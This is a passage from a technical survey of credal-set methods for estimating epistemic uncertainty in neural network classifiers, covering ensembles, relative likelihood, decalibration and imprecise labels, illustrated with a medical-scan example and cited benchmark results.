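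Three networks are a small sample of those that training could have produced, so their hull is probably too small, which is one argument for including the extra corners. But the corners come from the geometry of the intervals, and nothing suggests that a fourth network's prediction would have fallen near them.

### Wrapping an existing ensemble

*Credal Wrapper of Model Averaging for Uncertainty Estimation on Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues, 2024) applies the interval construction to an already trained ensemble or Bayesian network. Its example is three weather forecasters. The first gives sun a probability of 0.6 and splits the rest equally between rain and cloud. The second gives cloud 0.7, sun 0.2 and rain 0.1, and the third gives rain 0.7, cloud 0.2 and sun 0.1. The average is about 0.33 for rain, 0.30 for sun and 0.37 for cloud, which is nearly uniform, as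 if the forecasters had no opinion, although each has a clear favourite. The interval for rain, [0.1, 0.7], shows how much they disagree.

A user may still want a single prediction. The midpoints of the scan intervals are 0.6, 0.25 and 0.2, which add up to 1.05, so they are not a probability distribution. The wrapper instead moves every label the same fraction α of the way from its lower bound l_k to its upper bound u_k, and picks the α that makes the total equal to one:

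p_k = l_k + α × (u_k − l_k), where α = (1 − sum of lower bounds) / (sum of interval widths).

In the example, the lower bounds add up to 0.7, and so do the widths, so α is (1 − 0.7)/0.7, or about 0.43. The result, called the intersection probability, is about (0.586, 0.229, 0.186), close to the plain average of (0.600, 0.233, 0.167).

The wrapper requires no training beyond that of the ensemble, but an ensemble takes much longer to train than a single network. In a benchmark in *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026), a single network took about 30 minutes to train on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and an ensemble took about five hours. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the times were about 3 and 25 hours. The search for the entropies of the set also becomes slow with so many classes, so the wrapper can keep the most probable labels and merge the rest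 into one. The merged label covers only labels that were already on the list, so it does not account for unlisted classes.

The benchmark applied the wrapper to the same ten networks that formed the ordinary ensemble, then measured how well each method's uncertainty score separates unfamiliar images from familiar ones. The measure, AUROC, is the chance that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher score than a random familiar one, so guessing would achieve 50 percent. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the wrapper raised AUROC from 90.1 to 91.8 percent on unfamiliar images that resemble the training images, and from 92.8 to 95.2 percent on images that do not. On ImageNet, it raised AUROC from 78.3 to 80.0 percent and from 82.0 to 82.8 percent, respectively. The ordinary ensemble was slightly better on ImageNet at identifying its own likely errors and withholding those predictions.

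The networks were the same, so the gains must come from how each method summarizes them. The usual score for an ensemble, the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions, counts every member equally, while the intervals depend only on the extremes. If seven more networks repeated the first prediction in our example, the usual score would fall from 0.09 to 0.04 bits, but the intervals would stay the same. One network that disagrees with the rest is enough to keep the set wide. The choice of score can affect results far more than the wrapper does. When Hofman and colleagues replaced the entropy score of the ordinary ensemble with one based only on the most likely label, its result on the similar images dropped from 90.1 to 79.9 percent. A gain of one or two points is therefore weak evidence that sets represent ignorance better than distributions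 do.

### Discarding the outliers

*Credal ensembling in multi-class classification* (Nguyen, Zhang and Destercke, 2025) describes a method that also starts from an ordinary ensemble but uses the convex hull, and can leave some members out. The method first finds a representative distribution, which is the average if the designer uses Euclidean distance. It then discards the members farthest from that distribution, in a proportion the designer chooses.

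In the example, the three predictions lie 0.12, 0.21 and 0.19 from the average. Discarding one third of the members removes the second network, and the credal set shrinks to the line segment between the other two predictions. The upper probability of a malignant tumour falls from 0.4 to 0.2. This is an improvement if the second network was badly trained, but dangerous if it was the only one to respond to a real sign of malignancy. According to the wrapper paper, averaging has a similar problem, because it can produce a confident error when only a minority of the members favour the right class.

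The number of networks to discard depends on the purpose. *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) removed 8 of 20 networks in some of its experiments, to balance the size of the sets against how often they contain the true distribution. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) kept all ten of its networks, because earlier studies had found that this works best for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Hofman and colleagues also kept all ten, and credal ensembling scored 91.8 and 95.1 percent on CIFAR-10, nearly the same as the wrapper.

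### Intervals as outputs and as weights

*Credal Deep Ensembles for Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) starts from evidence that ordinary ensembles can estimate epistemic uncertainty poorly. Its networks have two outputs for each label, a lower and an upper probability, so the scan classifier would need six outputs instead of three. Training fits the upper bounds to all the examples in the usual way, but fits the lower bounds only to the examples on which the network currently does worst. The gap between the bounds is meant to show how much the prediction would change if future cases were more like these hard examples. An ensemble combines several such networks, which differ mainly in their random starting weights because they all use the same share of hard examples.

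Intervals can also go inside the network, as in *CreINNs* (Wang, Shariatmadar and colleagues, 2024), where every weight has a lower and an upper value and interval arithmetic carries these ranges through the layers. The range at the last layer is certain to include the result of every ordinary network whose weights lie within the limits, so one trained network covers infinitely many. These networks differ in their weights, as ensemble members do, but they are not trained separately. In tests on CIFAR-10 and chest X-rays, the uncertainty estimates were at least as good as those of ordinary ensembles.

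### Training for different futures

Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026) object in *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* that disagreement in most credal ensembles comes from random starting weights, and therefore mainly shows how sensitive training is to chance. They would rather the members differ because each is trained under a different assumption about how much future cases will differ from the training cases.

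Distributionally robust optimisation trains a network for the worst case within a range of possible future distributions. The practical version used here sorts each batch of training examples by error and trains the network only on the fraction δ with the highest error. This approximates preparing for a future in which any example could become up to 1/δ times as common. Setting δ to 1 gives ordinary training. The networks in the ensemble get evenly spaced values of δ, by default from 0.5 to 1. With three networks and batches of 128 scans, one would learn from the 64 scans with the highest error, another from the worst 96, and the third from all 128.

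Suppose infections are rare in the hospital's records and the networks often get them wrong. The network with a δ of 0.5 trains as if infections were more common, so it will tend to give C a higher probability on an ambiguous scan. The width of the interval for C would partly reflect doubt about whether future patients will resemble past ones.

The main test again used networks trained on CIFAR-10, with 20 members in the robust ensemble. The unfamiliar images came from Places365, a dataset of scenes, and from CIFAR-100, which has the same format as CIFAR-10 but different classes. The table gives AUROC in percent.

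| Method | Places365 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 90.0 | 90.6 |
| Credal Bayesian networks | 88.5 | 88.0 |
| Credal ensembling | 91.3 | 91.4 |
| Credal wrapper | 91.6 | 91.6 |
| Credal deep ensemble | 91.8 | 91.2 |
| Robust ensemble with intervals | 92.7 | 92.5 |

The robust ensemble combines a new training method with the interval construction, and the CIFAR-100 results let us compare their effects. Adding intervals to ordinary networks raised the score from 90.6 to 91.6. Robust training without intervals also reached 91.6, and the two together reached 92.5, so each contributed about one point. Replacing the intervals with the convex hull lowered the score by 0.2 points with 20 networks and 0.4 with five. Wang and colleagues explain that the extra distributions in the interval set raise the uncertainty of unfamiliar images more than that of familiar ones. Computing the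 uncertainty scores for an ordinary ensemble of five was also faster with intervals, taking 124 seconds compared with 308 for the hull. Robust training took only about 5 percent longer than ordinary training.

The examples with the largest errors may simply have wrong labels. When the researchers mislabelled 20 percent of the training images at random, the robust ensemble of five still scored 83.6 percent on CIFAR-100, against 81.7 for the wrapper. A version that gave extra weight to randomly chosen examples scored only 78.9, so it matters which examples get the extra weight. Random errors are a fairly easy test, however. If the hospital had recorded every patient with an unlisted disease D as malignant, the errors would be systematic, and training might push some members especially strongly to reproduce them.

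The method was also tested on tissue images from hospitals that used different makes of scanner from those used for the training images. When the most uncertain images were set aside first, the robust ensemble was the most accurate on the rest. There were only two labels, so the choice between hull and intervals could not have affected the results. The credal deep ensemble became less accurate on the remaining images as more of its uncertain images were set aside, so its intervals were misleading on this task.

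Raising the lowest δ from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the CIFAR-100 score of five networks by no more than 0.2 points. Wang and colleagues count this as robustness, and it does spare the designer a difficult choice. But it fits poorly with the intended interpretation of the networks' disagreement as doubt about future change, since one would then expect it to matter whether the networks prepare for a large change or a slight one.

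### One network in place of five

An ensemble has to run all its members for every prediction. Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues (2025), in *Credal Ensemble Distillation for Uncertainty Quantification*, avoid this by training a single student network to imitate the intervals of a five-member teacher ensemble. For three labels, the student outputs three intersection probabilities, three interval widths and the fraction α. In the scan example, it would learn to return probabilities of about 0.586, 0.229 and 0.186, widths of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, and a fraction of 0.43. Subtracting 0.43 × 0.2 from 0.586 then gives the lower bound of 0.5 for A.

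The student took 2.26 seconds to process the CIFAR-10 test images, while the five members took about 11. Training took longer, because the student can only start once the members have finished, and each pass through the data took it about as long as all five members together. Its accuracy was 92.2 percent, compared with 93.5 for the ensemble. Its probabilities were also less reliable, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 6.7 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for the ensemble.

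Yet the student detected unfamiliar images better than its teacher did. When the unfamiliar images were photographs of house numbers, the student scored 93.6 percent and the teacher 90.0. The gap was smaller when both used total uncertainty (92.5 against 91.5), and it disappeared with a larger, pre-trained type of network (94.8 against 94.9). Teachers with more members, up to 30, did not clearly produce better students.

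The student can outperform its teacher, but it saw the teacher's intervals only for training images, never for house numbers. When it gives a house number a wide interval, it is therefore extrapolating, and the teacher's five members might well agree about that image. The student can still be useful for flagging unfamiliar images, even though its credal set no longer records disagreement among actual networks. It is also unclear whether the method works with 100 or more classes, where most of the teacher's probabilities are close to zero and training may become unstable.

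### Probability for groups of classes

*Epistemic Deep Learning* uses a single random-set network, with no teacher, to produce a credal set. For each scan, the network divides a total mass of one among single labels and groups of labels. Mass on the group {benign, malignant} supports the scan being one or the other without specifying how much belongs to each label. The lower probability of an event is the total mass on labels and groups that lie entirely within it, and the upper probability is the total mass on those that overlap it.

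Suppose the network puts 0.5 on A and 0.1 each on B, C, {A, B}, {B, C} and {A, B, C}. The lower probability of A is 0.5, and its upper probability is 0.7, because {A, B} and {A, B, C} also contain A. The same calculation gives [0.1, 0.4] for B and [0.1, 0.3] for C. These are the same intervals we obtained from the three networks. Dividing the mass of each group equally among its labels gives a single prediction of about (0.583, 0.233, 0.183).

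Ten labels can form 1,013 groups of two or more, which is too many to be practical, so the method uses a limited number, for example 20. It selects them before training by looking for classes whose examples lie close together. Each training example still has one exact label, and the ideal output puts all the mass on that label. The mass on groups therefore comes from the network's failure to match its targets perfectly, much as an ensemble's disagreement comes from imperfect learning. In one of the thesis's demonstrations, the network's uncertainty about a handwritten 3 was low when the digit was rotated by up to 30 degrees in either direction and high beyond that.

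The thesis also applies the idea to a language model, which is rare for credal methods because training several large models is expensive. It adapts Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, and trains it on two question-and-answer datasets. A language model generates text by repeatedly choosing the next token, a word or piece of a word. The adapted model first assigns mass to tokens and groups of tokens, then converts these masses into a single distribution and draws the next token from it.

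A language model's fixed list of outcomes is less restrictive than the scan classifier's, because a model that chooses among pieces of words can spell out the name of a disease that nobody put on a list of diagnoses. But the credal set only concerns the next token. It may be wide because the same answer can be phrased in several ways, and it may be narrow in the middle of a word even though the whole diagnosis is wrong.

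### What the disagreement measures

The members of an ordinary ensemble share their training data, labels and architecture, but differ in their random starting weights and the random order of the training examples. In *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration*, Hofman, Löhr and colleagues (2026) describe credal sets built from such ensembles as ad hoc and hard to interpret, and prefer to include networks according to how well they explain the data.

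The disagreement can still reasonably be read as epistemic uncertainty. If the training scans determine what the prediction for a new scan should be, a good training algorithm should reach about the same answer from any starting point. If they do not, the answer may depend on chance. Disagreement therefore indicates that the scans do not determine the prediction, which fits the detection results above. Agreement is much weaker evidence that they do, because the networks may agree due to a shared bias in their architecture or error in their labels.

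The size of the credal set also depends on the number of networks. Adding a network can widen the hull or the intervals but cannot narrow them unless the designer also discards members. An ensemble of 20 may therefore produce a larger credal set than an ensemble of five trained on the same scans, even though the hospital knows no less. A width of 0.2 has no fixed meaning, so sizes are comparable only between inputs to the same ensemble.

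Epistemic uncertainty should also shrink with more data, so if disagreement shows where data are lacking, labelling the examples with the most disagreement should improve a model quickly. Hofman and colleagues tested this on two tabular datasets and on CIFAR-10. On one tabular dataset, a synthetic one with five classes, the credal wrapper's accuracy averaged 83.7 percent over the rounds, compared with 87.5 percent for a single network given random examples. On the other, the wrapper averaged 95.6 percent and the single network 93.4. The wrapper also did better than random choice on CIFAR-10, but mostly because an ensemble predicts better than a single network. Disagreement was an unreliable guide to which examples were worth labelling, though the researchers point out that the cause could be a poor estimate of epistemic uncertainty rather than a fault in the principle.

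A large ensemble can also have members that are not very independent of one another. Designers can save computation by sharing most of a network and training only separate final layers. On CIFAR-10, ten members of this kind detected unfamiliar images only at chance level, scoring 50.2 and 49.8 percent, although they were still good at flagging their own likely errors on familiar images. Ten fully separate networks scored 90.1 and 92.8 percent. Separate training does not guarantee independence either, because designers often start all the members from the same pre-trained weights. The benchmark's ImageNet ensemble was trained this way, and it scored 78.3 percent on similar unfamiliar images, compared with 77.7 percent for a single network.

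Disagreement may also shrink as networks grow. A 2025 study by Kirsch, discussed in Gillis and Trappenberg's *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), found that measured epistemic uncertainty can collapse in large models. Kirsch suggests that a large network already works like an ensemble internally. Ten such networks may then agree closely even where the data leave the prediction open, and a narrow credal set would overstate how much the data determine it. Gillis and Trappenberg still rate full ensembles of separately trained networks as the strongest source of uncertainty estimates, so switching to a method that needs less computation is not an obvious solution.

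A direct check is to ask several experts to label each image and see whether the credal set contains the resulting distribution of labels. Hofman and colleagues did this with microscope images of mouse bone, which had an average of about 15 expert labels each. Sets from ten networks contained the experts' distribution for only about 3 percent of the images, whether the sets were hulls or intervals. On two other collections, the figure was between 21 and 31 percent. These percentages are estimates, because 15 labels only roughly determine a distribution, but sets that nearly always miss the experts' distribution are very unlikely to contain all the plausible distributions.

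All members of these ensembles share the same list of labels, so each divides the probability among A, B and C. Suppose a second hospital trained its network with an output for D. Its prediction would not fit into the same triangle as the other three, and an interval for D could not run from the smallest to the largest probability, because three of the four networks have no output for D. Entering zeros would wrongly imply that those three had assigned D a probability of zero.

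## Building a credal set from how well models explain the data

An ensemble contains only the networks that its training runs happened to produce. Other networks might explain the training data just as well but make different predictions for a new scan. One way to account for them is to count a model as plausible if it explains the data nearly as well as the best model. The predictions of all plausible models then form the credal set, and nobody has to choose priors.

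### Relative likelihood

A model's likelihood is the probability it gives to the labels in the training data. Its relative likelihood is that number divided by the likelihood of the best model in the model class:

γ(h) = L(h) / L(best model).

The best model has a relative likelihood of 1. The designer chooses a threshold α between 0 and 1 and keeps every model whose relative likelihood is at least α, so a lower threshold gives a larger credal set. Löhr, Hofman and colleagues (2025), in *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood*, illustrate this with a fair coin that lands heads in 6 of 10 tosses. The best model gives heads a probability of 0.6. The true value of 0.5 has a relative likelihood of 0.82, so a threshold of 0.8 keeps it but 0.9 excludes it.

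The same calculation works for the hospital's 18 scans, of which 12 are benign (A), 6 are malignant (B) and none show an infection (C). If we ignore the images and set α to 0.15, the probability of A ranges from 0.44 to 0.85, that of B from 0.15 to 0.56 and that of C from 0 to 0.10. With ten times as many scans in the same proportions, the probability of A ranges only from 0.60 to 0.73.

Under certain conditions, the set of plausible models is also a confidence region, which means it contains the true model in a known share of repeated studies. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* bases this on Samuel Wilks's 1938 theorem. With a large amount of data, −2 log γ for the true model approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, whose shape depends on the number of unknown quantities. With one unknown probability, a threshold of 0.15 gives about 95 percent confidence,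 while a threshold of 0.95 gives only about 25 percent. With two unknown probabilities, as when there are three labels, a threshold of α gives confidence 1 − α, so a threshold of 0.95 gives just 5 percent. Raising the threshold therefore makes the set smaller and lowers the confidence.

The theorem assumes that the model class contains the true model. If it doesn't, more data only concentrate the set around the best approximation in the class. The theorem also requires, among other technical conditions, that the data can determine the model's parameters. Neural networks violate this condition because many different weight settings give identical predictions.

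### Searching for plausible networks

No one can check every network in the model class, so Löhr and colleagues search for plausible ones by training. They train one network in the usual way and treat it as the best model. They then give each further network its own target between α and 1, and stop training it when its relative likelihood reaches that target. With 20 networks and α at 0.2, the targets are spread from 0.2 to 1.

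Löhr and colleagues also add a large constant to one label's score in each network before training, so that one network starts with almost all its probability on A, another on B and another on C. The credal set therefore begins as the full triangle and shrinks during training. Without the added constants, the untrained networks would normally give every label about the same probability, and their credal set would be a tiny region at the centre of the triangle, which would represent little ignorance before any training. After training, Löhr and colleagues record the range of each label's probability over the networks, as the credal wrapper does.

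They tested the sets on data with many human labels per case, and trained on single labels drawn from these. In ChaosNLI, 100 people judged whether one sentence in each pair follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. CIFAR-10's test images have about 51 labels each. Coverage is the share of test cases whose credal set contains the distribution of human labels, and width is the average length of a label's probability interval.

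| Method | ChaosNLI coverage | ChaosNLI width | CIFAR-10 coverage | CIFAR-10 width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative likelihood, α = 0.2 | 85.1% | 0.69 | 75.4% | 0.23 |
| Relative likelihood, α = 0.8 | 41.0% | 0.37 | 58.1% | 0.11 |
| Relative likelihood, α = 0.95 | 26.0% | 0.26 | 54.3% | 0.08 |
| Credal wrapper | 45.3% | 0.39 | 45.0% | 0.04 |
| Credal Bayesian networks | 19.5% | 0.35 | 33.1% | 0.13 |

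The main advantage over the wrapper is that the designer can adjust a threshold. On ChaosNLI, the wrapper's result fell between those for thresholds of 0.2 and 0.8, so its sets were about as good for their size. High coverage also requires wide intervals. To reach 85 percent coverage on ChaosNLI, the intervals had to span more than two thirds of the possible range on average, so a user learns little about any one case.

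With α at 0.2 on CIFAR-10, the least accurate network classified 49 percent of the test images correctly, compared with 93.5 percent for the best model. The definition of relative likelihood multiplies probabilities over all the training images. Over tens of thousands of images, a value of 0.2 allows the probability of the right label to fall by an average of only a few thousandths of a percent per image, which could not lower accuracy by 44 points. Löhr and colleagues therefore seem to have compared the average likelihood per image, so that a threshold of 0.2 lets the typical probability of the right label fall to a fifth of its best value. If so, Wilks's theorem does not apply to these sets, and the threshold does not become stricter as data accumulate, because an average over 180 scans can be the same as one over 18.

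The model class of a large network is also too rich for this definition. Such a network can memorise almost any labels, so for nearly any prediction about a new scan there is some network that makes it and still fits all the training scans. An exact search would then return almost the full triangle every time. The sets in the table are smaller because training from the chosen starting points does not find most of those networks, so the sets' size depends on the search as well as the data. When Löhr and colleagues used a smaller starting constant on ChaosNLI, coverage fell. With a very large one, high thresholds gave wider sets than low ones, possibly because some networks never reached their targets.

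### Perturbing one trained network

Hofman and colleagues also use a likelihood threshold, but without training more networks. Their method, decalibration, distorts the predictions of one trained network until they no longer explain the data well enough.

A network computes a score for each label and then converts the scores into probabilities. Adding a constant t to the score for A multiplies the odds of A by e^t for every scan and leaves the ratio between B and C unchanged. Decalibration finds the largest and smallest t at which the relative likelihood on the training data is still at least α. The log-likelihood is concave in t, with a single peak, so the permitted values form one interval and a simple search can find each end. Each label needs two searches, and the results apply to every new scan.

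Suppose the permitted constants for A run from −0.5 to 0.5. If the network gives A a probability of 0.7 on some scan, the interval is about [0.59, 0.79]. If it gives A 0.99, the interval is about [0.984, 0.994]. Shifting the scores of several labels at once would cover more of the plausible predictions, but it would make the lower bounds much harder to find.

On CIFAR-10, training for decalibration took about 36 minutes, compared with 3.5 hours for ten networks trained to likelihood targets and 5.9 hours for an ordinary ensemble of ten. Prediction took 1.5 seconds instead of about 11.5. Decalibration also gave a better trade-off between coverage and width than the sets of Löhr and colleagues at high coverage, and a similar one at medium coverage.

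The drawback is that the credal set depends on the scan only through the network's prediction. Two scans with the same three probabilities get the same set, even if only one of them resembles the training scans. The width of the set therefore cannot show that a scan is unfamiliar unless the prediction already does. Such sets match those of trained ensembles on coverage, which suggests that good coverage depends mostly on having intervals of a suitable width around a good prediction.

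Decalibration needs only a model's scores, so it also works for models that few people could retrain, such as TabPFN. This network was trained on about 130 million artificial tables and classifies the rows of a new table using labelled examples supplied with it. Tables rarely come with known probabilities, so Hofman and colleagues fitted a simpler model to each table, treated its predicted distributions as the truth and drew new labels from them. TabPFN's credal sets were small and often contained those distributions.

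They also used TabPFN's uncertainty to choose which rows to label next, which improved accuracy faster than choosing rows at random. This is useful in practice, but it doesn't show that the credal sets added anything. In each round, the constants are the same for every row, so the ranking depends only on TabPFN's ordinary predictions. Comparing it with a ranking based on those predictions alone would have been more informative.

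The other example is CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text. To use it as a classifier, one writes a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" for each label and picks the label whose phrase best fits the image. Hofman and colleagues did not have CLIP's training data, so they measured likelihood on the CIFAR-10 training images. CLIP classified 89 percent of the test images correctly with English phrases but only 9 percent with Swahili phrases, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. For a picture of a bird, the credal sets were narrow in English and wide in Swahili, which uses the same word for "bird" and "aeroplane".

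A narrow credal set can still be badly wrong. BiomedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained on biomedical images, misclassified a melanoma with high confidence and little epistemic uncertainty. Ordinary CLIP classified the same image correctly, with more uncertainty, although it is less accurate on skin images overall.

With a model like CLIP, a doctor could add disease D to the list by typing its name, without training a new output, but would still have to think of D. Hofman and colleagues acknowledge that uncertainty for such models should also reflect the choice of labels and wording, which their credal sets do not reflect.

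### Counting the evidence near a new case

*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, published in October 2026, introduces CreWare, a method in which the width depends on how much training data resembles the new case. CreWare selects distributions over the labels by how well they explain the data near this one scan, rather than selecting networks by how well they explain all the data.

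CreWare starts from an ordinary trained network and uses its embeddings, the lists of numbers by which the network represents each image just before it computes the scores. Images that the network treats as similar have embeddings close together. Each training image i gets a weight between 0 and 1 that falls with the distance between its embedding z_i and that of the new image, z:

w_i = exp(−‖z − z_i‖² / 2σ²).

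This function is called a Gaussian kernel, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The evidence for label k, e_k(x), is the total weight of the training images with that label, and the total evidence, e(x), is the sum of e_k(x) over all labels. The local estimate for label k is p̂_k = e_k(x)/e(x). If the nearby benign scans have a total weight of 4.5 and the nearby malignant ones 0.5, the total evidence is 5 and the estimate is 0.9 for benign (A) and 0.1 for malignant (B).

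CreWare then treats the evidence as if it were a count of cases. The relative likelihood of a distribution p is the product over all labels of (p_k/p̂_k) raised to the power e_k(x). Its logarithm is −e(x) × KL(p̂‖p), where

KL(p̂‖p) = Σ p̂_k log(p̂_k/p_k)

is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far p is from the estimate, which is zero when they are equal. Requiring the relative likelihood to be at least α therefore gives the set of all p with

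KL(p̂‖p) ≤ log(1/α) / e(x).

The right-hand side is the radius of a region around the estimate, and halving the evidence doubles this radius. Finally, CreWare takes the range of each label's probability over the region. The table shows these intervals when the estimate is 0.9 for A, 0.1 for B and 0 for C, and α is 0.95.

| Evidence | Radius | Interval for A | Upper probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|
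| 50 | 0.001 | [0.886, 0.913] | 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.010 | [0.852, 0.937] | 0.010 |
| 0.5 | 0.103 | [0.715, 0.984] | 0.098 |
| 0.05 | 1.026 | [0.229, 1.000] | 0.642 |

Every row has the same estimate, so decalibrating a network with these predictions would have given the same set for each. In CreWare, a label with no nearby cases also becomes possible again as evidence becomes scarcer, much as in the imprecise Dirichlet model.

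The scale of the evidence is partly a convention. CreWare sets σ to 0.55 times the typical distance between a training image and its nearest neighbour. At the typical distance, a training image counts as 0.19 of a case, and at twice that distance, as about 0.001. A larger σ would raise the evidence and narrow every set, so its role is similar to that of the number of imaginary cases in the Dirichlet model. CreWare also treats nearby images as if they were repeated observations of the same patient, which assumes that images with similar embeddings have similar label probabilities. Wilks's theorem does not cover this, and the paper leaves open whether the sets can have formal guarantees.

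The main test of whether the sets widen under unfamiliar conditions used BloodMNIST, a collection of small blood cell images. The researchers trained networks on clean images, then tested them on images with 11 types of corruption at five levels of severity. As severity increased, accuracy fell substantially and CreWare's sets became much wider, while those of the other credal methods, including the wrapper, decalibration and the networks trained to likelihood targets, barely grew. The pattern was the same for CIFAR-10 images with 15 types of corruption.

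This is a real advantage over sets that stay narrow while the classifier fails. But the results are averages over all images at each severity, so they do not show that the widest sets belonged to the images that the classifier got wrong. Nor do they show whether the wider sets contained the right distributions. Some growth is also built in, since corruption that moves an embedding away from the training data reduces the evidence whether or not the prediction is still correct. (The paper also reports good results at detecting unfamiliar images, and combines the sets with a cautious decision rule.)

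Suppose a scan of the unlisted disease D looks like nothing in the training data. The evidence approaches zero, the radius grows without limit, and the credal set fills the whole triangle over A, B and C. Still, no distribution in that triangle gives D any probability. If the hospital had put D on the list, D's upper probability would have risen just as C's does in the table, even with no training cases of D.

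The evidence may also stay high for a scan of D, because the network learned its embeddings to tell A, B and C apart and may have discarded whatever distinguishes D from B. The scan's embedding can then fall in the middle of the malignant ones, producing a narrow set around the wrong answer. The paper acknowledges that CreWare relies on the quality of the embeddings and that its sensitivity to them needs more study.

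### When the labels themselves are uncertain

All these methods take the training labels as given. *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation*, from September 2026, deals with uncertainty in the labels. If ten radiologists examine a scan and seven call it benign, two malignant and one an infection, a majority vote records it as benign, as if all ten had agreed. Recording the shares (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) preserves the disagreement but treats them as exact.

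The paper replaces the recorded label with a credal set. The only constraint is that the most popular label's probability must be at least its share of the votes, so the scan's credal label contains every distribution that gives A at least 0.7. In the triangle, this is a smaller triangle with corners (1, 0, 0), (0.7, 0.3, 0) and (0.7, 0, 0.3). If all ten radiologists agree on a scan, its credal label is a single point.

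One network then learns from these sets through two output layers, called heads. The pessimistic head minimises its loss under the worst distribution in the credal label, which puts the free 0.3 on the label to which this head currently gives the lowest probability. The optimistic head minimises its loss under the best distribution, which puts the free 0.3 on the label to which that head gives the highest probability. If both heads currently predict (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the pessimistic head trains towards (0.7, 0, 0.3) and the optimistic head towards (1, 0, 0). For a new scan, the credal set is the line segment between the two heads' predictions, and the uncertainty score is half the sum of the absolute differences between those predictions.

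If the network had to fit only our scan and could do so perfectly, the optimistic head would predict (1, 0, 0) and the pessimistic head (0.7, 0.15, 0.15), the safest prediction when the remaining 0.3 could be split among the classes in any way. The uncertainty score would be 0.3, the same as the share left open in the label. The predicted set would be the segment between these two points, where B and C always have equal probabilities, so it would exclude the radiologists' distribution, (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), which the credal label contained.

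The paper proves a bound on the error of the two heads' average prediction, with a penalty that grows as the labels become less precise. The proof assumes that each credal label contains the true distribution. A label that contains the radiologists' distribution may not contain the true one, since the radiologists may all share the same bias. The bound also applies only to the average prediction, so it does not guarantee that the segment contains the true distribution. In tests using labels from humans who disagreed, labels predicted by another network, and artificially softened labels, the paper reports a good balance of accuracy, reliable probabilities and the ability to set aside doubtful cases.

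It is less clear that the width represents ignorance. If 700 of 1,000 radiologists had called the scan benign, we would know the distribution of expert opinion quite precisely, but the credal label would be as wide as if seven of ten had. The width measures how divided the experts are, regardless of how many there were. Some of that division may reflect real ambiguity in the scan, which more opinions would not remove.

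Disagreement among experts could still be a sign of a missing label. If the training data include a patient with D, the radiologists may split four, three and three among A, B and C because none of the three fits. The credal label is then wide, and the classifier may learn to be uncertain about similar scans. But a radiologist who suspected something other than A, B or C had no way to record it.

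## Measuring a credal set and testing whether it contains the truth

The methods above produce credal sets of many shapes, from line segments to pentagons. A hospital that wants to send the scans its model is least sure about to a specialist has to reduce each set to a number so that it can rank them. It also needs to know whether the sets contain the true distributions, because a small set that misses the truth is more dangerous than a large one.

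### Four measures of size

The three networks' intervals, [0.5, 0.7] for benign (A), [0.1, 0.4] for malignant (B) and [0.1, 0.3] for infection (C), define a credal set that we can measure in several ways. The most obvious measure is volume, which is the length of an interval for two labels and an area for three. This set covers 7 percent of the triangle of distributions. Sale, Caprio and Hüllermeier (2023), in *Is the Volume of a Credal Set a Good Measure for Epistemic Uncertainty?*, conclude that volume works well with two labels but not with more.

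One problem with area is that it is zero for any line segment, including the credal set for the bag of 100 marbles, even though the probability of blue in that set ranges from 0 to 0.7. With many labels, volume also becomes very sensitive to small changes. A set over 100 labels can have 99 dimensions, and shrinking it by 1 percent in every direction then removes 63 percent of its volume.

The entropy difference, which several of the methods above use as their epistemic score, is the largest entropy in the set minus the smallest. In the example, the largest is 1.5 bits, at (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), and the smallest is 1.157 bits, at (0.7, 0.1, 0.2), so the difference is 0.343 bits. Hüllermeier, Destercke and Shaker object in *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that this score depends on where the set lies as well as on its size. With two labels, an interval from 0.4 to 0.6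 scores only 0.03 bits, while one from 0 to 0.2 scores 0.72 bits, although only the first leaves open which label is more probable. The score also reaches its maximum whenever the set contains the centre of the triangle and one corner. The line from the centre to corner A therefore scores the same as the whole triangle, although A is at least as probable as B and C everywhere on that line.

The entropy difference comes from a scheme that uses the largest entropy to measure total uncertainty and the smallest to measure aleatoric uncertainty. The full triangle includes the corners, where entropy is zero, so the scheme assigns zero aleatoric uncertainty to someone who knows nothing. Hüllermeier and colleagues point out that such a person does not know how random the outcome is, and that zero is only a lower bound. They also doubt that aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty should add up to a total,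 since the first concerns the outcome and the second concerns its probabilities.

The generalised Hartley measure starts from a simpler case, in which we know only that the answer is on some list. Ralph Hartley's measure from 1928 is the logarithm of the length of the list, so "benign or malignant" has an uncertainty of 1 bit. To extend this to a credal set, we convert its lower probabilities into masses on labels and groups of labels, like those that the random-set network produced. The measure is then

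GH = Σ m(G) × log₂|G|,

where m(G) is the mass on group G and |G| is the number of labels in it. In the example, the lower probabilities of A, B and "A or B" are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.7, which leaves a mass of 0.1 for the group {A, B}. The groups {B, C} and {A, B, C} also get 0.1 each, and {A, C} gets nothing. The measure is therefore 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 × log₂ 3, or 0.358 bits. It is zero for any single distribution, as a measure of ignorance should be. Its main drawback is the amount of computation, because ten labels form 1,023 groups and 100 labels form more than 10³⁰.

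Maximum mean imprecision is the largest gap between the upper and lower probability of any event. In the example it is 0.3, from the interval for B. It is easy to interpret, but it depends only on the event with the largest gap, so it does not show whether other events also have large gaps. Computing it exactly may require checking every event, though an upper bound is faster to compute.

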